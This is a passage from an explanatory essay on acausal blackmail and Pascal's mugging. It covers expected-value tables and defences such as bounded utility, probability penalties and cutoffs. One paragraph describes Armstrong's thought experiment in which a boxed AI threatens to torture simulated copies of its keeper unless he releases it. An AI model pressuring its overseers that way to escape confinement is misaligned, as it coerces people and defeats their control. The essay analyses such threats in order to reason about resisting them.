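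Agents in different galaxies can't sign an agreement or send payments. A version called renegotiation comes closer to their situation because it uses programs that can respond to each other's code. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé developed it in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Each agent keeps its usual policy but adds a clause under which they move to an outcome both prefer if the other agent has a similar clause and their policies would lead to conflict. Kokotajlo's two punishers could then make the same demands as before without going to war when those demands were incompatible. Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each would choose to add the clause, and neither would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. But both need the clause before they fix their policies, and a blackmailer who threatens everyone without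 examining anyone's program won't see the clause.

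## The least convenient possible blackmailer: unlimited harm and full persuasion

The least convenient possible blackmailer is designed so that none of the sensible reasons the woman with the monument had for refusing to build it still apply. Each stipulation removes one defence that protected victims in earlier cases.

### Closing the exits one at a time

Suppose the blackmailer loses nothing by destroying the colony. The target can no longer object that it wouldn't bother to carry out a threat that had already failed. This also weakens the argument that a policy of refusing deters threats, since the blackmailer loses nothing by threatening refusers. If there is even a one in a million chance that it has misjudged a refuser and she will give in, it gains on average by threatening her. Yudkowsky's method of giving in only some of the time also fails.

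A blackmailer that loses nothing by destroying the colony may still have no reason to do it, so suppose that it has also bound itself to destroy the colony whenever it predicts a refusal. Like the program in Mechanical Blackmail that even its author couldn't stop, it follows a fixed rule. It adopted this rule without considering how she would respond, so she can't pre-empt it by committing to refuse. It isn't bluffing, and it won't relent if she stands firm.

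She also has to know this. Yudkowsky's main objection to Roko's argument was that nobody knows enough about a distant agent for its real intentions to affect what they do. So suppose she can read the blackmailer's code, or that Omega, who never lies, has told her what it contains. She might reply that she would never have looked, since the blackmailer can influence her only if she knows. The blackmailer could threaten to punish people who don't look, but that threat would affect her only if she already knew about it. In the least convenient case, she wakes up one morning already knowing what the code contains.

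If she is certain of all this and the colony is worth more to her than the monument, then according to EDT and the policy-based theories she should build, even if the harm isn't enormous. She will rarely be certain, but if the designer can make the harm as large as needed, it is enough for her to give the other stipulations some small probability.

Finally, suppose she spends as long as she likes examining the argument for paying and never finds a mistake. She then can't dismiss the conclusion by assuming she must have gone wrong somewhere.

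### Why a large enough harm favours paying

Let D be the damage, P the price of preventing it, and r and s the chances that a refuser and a payer receive a threat. As before, refusing is the better policy if r × D is less than s × P. If r is fixed and isn't zero, a designer can always make this condition fail by increasing D. For example, if the price is $1,000 and every payer receives a threat, refusing is better only if r × D is less than $1,000.

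| Chance that a refuser receives a threat | Damage above which paying is the better policy |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in a million | $1 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | $1 quadrillion |

So even a very sensitive blackmailer, which almost never threatens refusers, can make paying the better policy. Refusers are safe at every level of damage only if r is zero or shrinks fast enough as D grows.

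This calculation assumes that paying always works. Let f be the chance that a payer who receives a threat suffers the damage anyway. Her expected loss is then s × (P + f × D), and paying is the better policy only if

(r − s × f) × D > s × P.

In Mechanical Blackmail with an error rate of 0.0009, the results are as follows.

| Chance that payment fails | When paying is the better policy |
|---|---|
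| 0 | if the damage is above about $1.1 million |
| 0.05 per cent | if the damage is above $2.5 million |
| 0.09 per cent or more | never |

As the damage grows, the size of the blackmailer's demand matters less, and the better policy is the one that makes her less likely to suffer the damage. If that policy is refusing, greater damage strengthens the case for it.

Payment can also fail because the victim runs out of money. Suppose she has $10,000, and a hundred blackmailers each demand $1,000 from anyone they expect to be willing to pay. If none of them checks on the others, a willing payer receives a hundred threats, can pay only ten, and suffers the damage ninety times. If each blackmailer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of threatening a refuser, a refuser suffers it 0.01 times on average, so she should refuse however large the damage is. The designer therefore has to stipulate that payment works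 and that no rivals will ask for the same money.

### Pascal's mugging

The difficulty with unlimited harm is older than most of the blackmail cases. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should wager on God's existence, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) showed that a similar argument works with finite stakes. In its example, a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

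The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing about 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is larger by more than any everyday comparison can convey.

Yudkowsky assumes a complexity prior, like the one in the argument about Bob. Magic powers take a long program to describe, so they are extremely improbable. But a very short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so raising the number of victims from a thousand to 3↑↑↑↑3 makes the threat only slightly less probable. Suppose its probability is written as a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has characters and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by this probability still gives a number of roughly the same unimaginable size.

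Yudkowsky didn't think anyone should pay, and said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than do so, but he couldn't identify the mistake in the calculation. He worried that an artificial agent built to follow such calculations would hand over the money, where a person would laugh and walk away.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced the threat with a promise in his 2009 dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a magical reward the next day. The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain is 100 days for giving up one. Pascal thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good, so he hands over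 the wallet.

The same method can make an agent do almost anything. *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan's proposal for designing artificial agents, gives the general calculation. Suppose an agent would pay $1 million to avoid doing something, and thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that a stranger will keep his promises. If the stranger promises a reward worth more than $1 quintillion, the agent will do it. The stranger never has to deliver the reward, and he can reverse any of the agent's other preferences with further promises.

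A policy of refusing blackmail can't deter a mugger who approaches whoever is passing. With such a mugger, r equals s, and if enough people are at stake, paying is the better policy even if it only slightly raises the chance of saving them. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 LessWrong post, is therefore too quick to claim that the threat version disappears if the victim commits herself to ignoring blackmail and accepting only beneficial trades. The post is right that a policy of refusing doesn't help Pascal, because Bostrom's mugger offers him a trade and makes no threat that the policy could deter.

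In acausal blackmail, the number of threats the victim faces also depends on her readiness to pay. A person who pays muggers will attract more of them only once word gets around, but an agent that can predict her doesn't need to wait for that. If her policy is to pay whenever someone might do enough harm, every such agent has a reason to become someone who might do it. Her policy therefore raises s, and if she faces more demands than she can meet, it may also raise her chance of suffering the harm.

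### When the victim may be a simulation

A blackmailer can increase the harm, and make the victim fear that she will suffer it herself, by making copies of her. Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI confined to a computer, trying to get its keeper to release it. The AI says it has created several million conscious copies of him, each with exactly his experiences of the last five minutes, and will torture every copy that refuses to release it. It then asks how sure he is that he isn't one of them.

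In a well-known philosophical example, the blackmailer needs only one copy. Dr Evil receives a message saying that someone has made a duplicate of him, which is now having the same experiences as he is, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. If Dr Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, he should surrender to avoid the risk of being tortured.

The woman with the monument is in a similar position if the distant blackmailer simulates her and tortures the simulations that refuse to build. Let e be the probability that such a blackmailer exists, and N the number of simulations it runs. As with John's coloured lights, the probability that she is one of the simulations depends on whether she gives each possible world more weight the more copies of her it contains. If she does, the probability is eN/(1 + eN). If she doesn't, it is e × N/(N + 1), which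 is never more than e.

Suppose e is one in a million and the blackmailer runs a billion simulations. She is 99.9 per cent likely to be a simulation under the first formula, and the chance is about one in a million under the second. If the torture would be as bad for her as losing $1 million, refusing has an expected cost of about $999,000 under the first formula and $1 under the second. Running more simulations can therefore make up for the blackmailer being unlikely, but only under the first formula.

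They also remove her protection under CDT. A simulated woman is inside the blackmailer's computer, so refusing would cause her own torture. If she thinks she is probably simulated, she should build under CDT.

A policy-based agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure refused wherever anyone ran it. The keeper of the sealed computer might have a policy of switching it off as soon as he hears such a threat. An agent able to copy him exactly should know this and stay silent. Similarly, if the distant blackmailer runs its billion simulations only when it expects the original woman to build, refusing prevents all of them except perhaps one needed to make the prediction. But if it has bound itself to run them all regardless, building saves a billion copies from torture, and adding copies is just another way to make D large.

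A blackmailer probably couldn't make the copies. A few hours of conversation wouldn't give the sealed agent enough information to reconstruct its keeper's mind, and a distant agent has never observed the woman at all. A rough imitation wouldn't have the experiences she is having now, so she could rule out being one. A blackmailer with vast resources might simulate every possible person, including her, but almost none of those simulated people would correspond to someone who could build it a real monument.

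She could also try to outnumber the tortured copies by resolving that, if she ever has the means, she will simulate herself in this same position and reward the copies that refuse. If she would run more simulations than the blackmailer, a woman in her position who refuses would be more likely to be rewarded than tortured. But she will probably never have the resources to do this, and the blackmailer can respond by running more simulations of its own.

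### Limiting how bad an outcome can be

Unlimited harm works only against someone for whom there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be. The simplest defence is to have a bounded utility function, meaning one that never goes beyond some best and worst values. Suppose the badness of n deaths is

1 billion × n/(n + 1 billion).

One death then counts for about 1 unit, and no number of deaths counts for more than 1 billion units. If giving in would lose her 1 unit, and she thinks refusing has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the deaths, she can refuse whatever number the blackmailer names, including 3↑↑↑↑3.

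The drawback is that she cares very little about people beyond a certain number. By this formula, the first billion deaths count for 500 million units. Going from 10 billion deaths to 100 billion adds only about 81 million, so those 90 billion deaths count for less than a sixth as much as the first billion. Someone who thinks each death is as bad as any other will find this hard to accept.

The limit also has to be low enough to make refusing the better choice. If the threat is a billion deaths and she thinks refusing has a one in a million chance of causing them, refusing has an expected loss of 500 units, so she should still pay. Razdan also objects that a limit chosen to stop muggings looks ad hoc, since it adjusts the agent's values to fit a decision theory that was supposed to serve them. Razdan's other objection is that a mugger might offer something that raises the limit itself, such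 as a longer life in which to enjoy rewards.

### Making the probability fall as the harm grows

Another defence keeps the victim's values the same but makes her more sceptical of larger claims. Baumann (2009) replied to Bostrom in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger becomes less likely to keep his promise as the promised amount rises. Early in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal similarly thinks he is much less likely to receive 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger avoids this objection by asking for a single probability that he will keep any promise he makes, and only then choosing what to promise.

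*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that the mugger is right, since the same magic would supply any amount. A commenter replied that Pascal should revise his estimate once he hears the promise, because the mugger is quite likely to keep a promise to do a card trick but very unlikely to provide quadrillions of days of life. This is right, but it doesn't settle how far the estimate should fall. To protect Pascal, it must fall at least as fast as the promised reward grows. Another commenter saw no reason to expect this, because a simple process in the right place might have enormous effects.

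Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue with a Pascal who tries this defence. He puts the probability that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss at

1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

The expected reward is then always less than a millionth of a day, however many days the mugger promises. So the mugger introduces his Boss, who says that whenever the mugger promises x days, 2ˣ accomplices will silently promise the same. Pascal has guessed that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2ˣ, which exactly offsets the number of accomplices. Each possible promise now adds as much as a millionth of a day to the expected reward, and because there are infinitely many possible promises, the total has no limit. This is true even if Pascal thinks the chance that the accomplices are real is only one in 1,000 quadrillion.

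Pascal can replace x with 2ˣ in his formula, and the total becomes tiny again. But the mugger points out that Pascal's only reason for choosing the new formula was to keep his wallet, and that he would have to change it again if the Boss were more generous.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for at least some scepticism of this kind. If one person can decide the fate of N others, very few people can be in that position, so anyone who seems to be in it should start with a probability of around 1/N that they really are. The expected number of deaths would then be about one, however large N is.

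The drawback is that she may never believe a true claim. If she gives the claim a prior probability of 1/N, she needs evidence about N times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. With a trillion people at stake, that is far stronger than most evidence anyone gets. With 3↑↑↑↑3 at stake, no experience would be enough, even one that would ordinarily count as overwhelming evidence, because she would always be more likely to be hallucinating. On this view, the designer can't stipulate that the woman understands the blackmailer, because no experience could show her that it was capable of so much harm.

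Yudkowsky considered a different penalty, on hypotheses that would take a lot of computing to run. This would lower the probability that 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people exist, but also the probability that galaxies are real, since lights painted on a backdrop would take much less computing.

A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposed a more general requirement, the Anti-Mugging Axiom, under which the probability of any event multiplied by its utility must stay below some limit, given what the agent knows. Another commenter asked how high the limit should be. If the limit is worth 20 happy years of life, muggers can take nearly everything the agent has, and if it is much lower, she may not bother to save for retirement.

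### Ignoring tiny probabilities

She could instead treat any probability below some cutoff as zero. Razdan bases the cutoff on the chance that the agent's reasoning has failed completely, through faulty hardware, hallucination or deception. If this chance is one in 10 billion, she ignores any less likely hypothesis, because evidence for it would more probably mean that her reasoning had failed. This gives a reason for choosing one cutoff over another, but it doesn't obviously justify ignoring the harm. The chance that her reasoning has failed is no reason to pay or to refuse, unless failure makes one choice better than the other.

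A cutoff also makes her choices depend on how finely she divides the possibilities. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, the mugger might knock Pascal out at any of a vast number of slightly different moments. Pascal should step back, even though a knockout at any particular moment is almost impossible. If she divides an event with a 10 per cent chance into 10 billion equally likely versions, each has a chance of one in 100 billion. If she ignored each version, she would ignore the whole event. She could add up the probabilities of related possibilities before applying the cutoff, but then she would also have to do this for all the blackmailers who might exist, and their total probability could exceed the cutoff.

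If a threat's probability is even slightly above the cutoff, its unlimited harm counts in full. With a cutoff of one in 10 billion, she ignores a threat that has a one in 11 billion chance of being real, but may give up everything she owns over one with a one in 9 billion chance. Razdan also suggests that a group of independent agents could use a lower cutoff, since they would rarely all fail at once. The group might then pay a blackmailer that each member would ignore alone.

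### Blackmailers who cancel each other out

A familiar objection to Pascal's wager is that for every god who rewards believers, there may be another who rewards only atheists. Likewise, for every blackmailer who will destroy a colony unless the woman builds a monument, there may be another who will destroy a colony if she builds it.

Yudkowsky thought this objection worked better against the wager than against the mugging. People can easily argue that two infinite amounts cancel, but finite expected harms cancel exactly only if they are equal. Suppose the first kind of blackmailer has a probability of one in a trillion, and the opposite kind is 1 per cent less likely. The two probabilities differ by one in 100 trillion, so she should still pay if the harm is more than 100 trillion times as bad as paying.

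Hiller and Hasan defend the objection. In their dialogue, a stranger asks the mugger to suppose that someone else will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing him. The mugger has drawn Pascal's attention to one remote possibility, but this doesn't make it any more likely than its opposite. Some remote possibilities may be more likely than others, but Pascal has no reason to think that those favouring payment have a greater total expected value than those favouring refusal.

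He can ignore only the small risks that are balanced by opposite possibilities. Stepping away from the mugger makes it less likely that the mugger will knock him out, and driving a car is slightly more likely to harm the climate than to help it, so he can't ignore those risks. People could misuse this reasoning to dismiss any unwelcome risk, since they can always imagine an opposite one.

Some commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* thought the mugger's words upset the balance between the possibilities that favor paying and those that favor refusing, because people do what they say more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan reply that someone with such powers would have little need for a wallet, so his demand is evidence that he doesn't have them. That is plausible, but it makes every story in which he has powers less likely, including those in which he rewards a refusal, so it doesn't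 show that the remaining possibilities balance.

In the acausal case, nobody has said anything to the woman, so she has no such words to weigh. But a blackmailer who wants monuments gains something by demanding them, while an opposing blackmailer would have to specially dislike monuments, much as Anti-Bob had to hate Bob. A designer can also remove the opposing blackmailers by having Omega tell her that either this blackmailer exists or none does.

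Even if the possibilities do cancel, that shows only that building wouldn't help. The woman isn't any safer, because one blackmailer or the other may still destroy a colony whatever she does.

### Arguments that the victim cannot check

Yudkowsky wondered whether his refusal to pay came from an instinct to resist arguments that anyone could make. If someone's policy is to pay whenever she can't refute an argument for paying, anyone clever enough to make such an argument can take her money. If she ignores such arguments, people have little reason to make them.

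But some alarming arguments are correct. An engineer may warn a town that its dam is about to fail, using calculations that no resident can follow. Residents who ignored every argument they couldn't check would stay in their homes. They could make an exception for claims that independent experts have checked, but there are no independent experts on a distant blackmailer.

Giving such arguments less weight isn't enough to protect the victim. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 arguments that look this good contain a mistake. This divides the expected harm by 1,000, but the blackmailer can make up for it by threatening 1,000 times as many people. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) has a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and asks how far this would help him plan against future muggings. Allowing for a fixed chance of error wouldn't protect him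 from an unlimited promise. Always refusing would, but he would need a further reason to do so, such as a limit on how much he can value any outcome or the fact that people exploit anyone who doesn't always refuse.

The designer also stipulates that the argument is persuasive enough to survive scrutiny. This could mean that the argument gives the victim good evidence that the threat is real, or only that it convinces her that it is.

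The difference shows up in how far her belief should change. The odds that the threat is real, after she finds herself convinced, should be the earlier odds multiplied by

P(convinced | real)/P(convinced | not real).

Suppose she first put the odds that the threat was real at one to a million. If a message would convince 90 per cent of people when the threat was real and 9 per cent when it wasn't, becoming convinced should raise her odds to ten to a million. If a brilliant persuader would convince 90 per cent of people either way, her odds should not change, because her certainty would reflect the persuader's skill and not whether the threat was real.

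A blackmailer that could convince anyone its threats were real would gain nothing by carrying them out, just as Roko's agent gains nothing by punishing people who can't tell whether it is bluffing. The designer can insist that the blackmailer is bound to do the harm anyway, but the threat would then work through manipulation, and the harm would add nothing to its effect.

A distant blackmailer can't persuade anyone in either way, because it can't send a message. The woman found the argument on Earth or worked it out herself, and that particular agent's existence has no effect on whether it convinces her. At most, the argument can show her what a certain kind of agent would do, so she needs other evidence that such an agent exists.

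Decision theories take an agent's beliefs as given, so none of them can protect someone who has come to believe in a threat without good evidence. If a policy-based agent were wrongly convinced that a blackmailer would ignore her policy, she would give in. She could only have protected herself earlier, by refusing to listen or by distrusting conclusions she reached under pressure.

### Whether the case is coherent

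No contradiction arises when there is one blackmailer, the harm is finite and the victim knows the blackmailer's rule. The blackmailer fixes its rule before predicting the victim, and she only has to read the rule, so the two don't have to simulate each other endlessly.

Such a blackmailer is much like a natural hazard. Buying a flood barrier doesn't make floods more likely, and nobody thinks a homeowner should refuse to buy one on principle. The designer has made the blackmailer's rule independent of the woman's policy, so refusing can't deter it and the usual argument for refusing doesn't apply. The woman can pay this blackmailer and still consistently refuse to pay the researcher, who releases the virus only when she expects payment.

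Unlimited harm is harder to make coherent. If she believes there might be blackmailers capable of ever greater harms, and their probabilities don't fall fast enough as the harms grow, her expected loss has no finite value, like the expected reward in Pascal's alley after the Boss arrives. This is true whether she builds or refuses, since some of those blackmailers might punish her for building. Minimising expected loss then gives her no way to choose between the two, and so no reason to build.

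The designer can avoid this by stipulating only one possible blackmailer, with one definite harm, but then the harm isn't unlimited. For any definite harm, refusing is the better policy if the chance of receiving a threat is low enough, though it may have to be absurdly low. "As large as needed" means that the designer can change the case after hearing the victim's reply, but the victim in any single case faces a fixed harm.

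The stipulation about scrutiny also needs care. If it means that the argument for paying is sound, she should pay, but only because the scenario's designer has stipulated that the argument is right. If it means only that she can't find a flaw, the argument may still have one, and how much to trust such arguments remains open.

Being able to describe this blackmailer doesn't give anyone a reason to pay it. Omega vouches for every detail in the story, but nobody does in the real world. Someone who goes from "I would pay if I knew all this" to "it might be true, so I should pay now" has to rely on the reasoning in Pascal's mugging. That reasoning requires her values to have no limit, or at least a very high one, and her probabilities to fall slowly enough as the threatened harm grows. She also needs some reason to think that opposing possibilities don't cancel out.

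She would also have to know what the blackmailer wants her to do. A real person has no idea whether a distant agent wants a monument, wants her to leave its rivals' monuments unbuilt, or wants something she has never thought of. When the harm is very large, the better policy is the one that makes it less likely, but she has no evidence that any particular act would do so. The one effect she can partly foresee counts against obeying, since a habit of obeying imagined blackmailers would give any agent that could predict her a reason to blackmail her.
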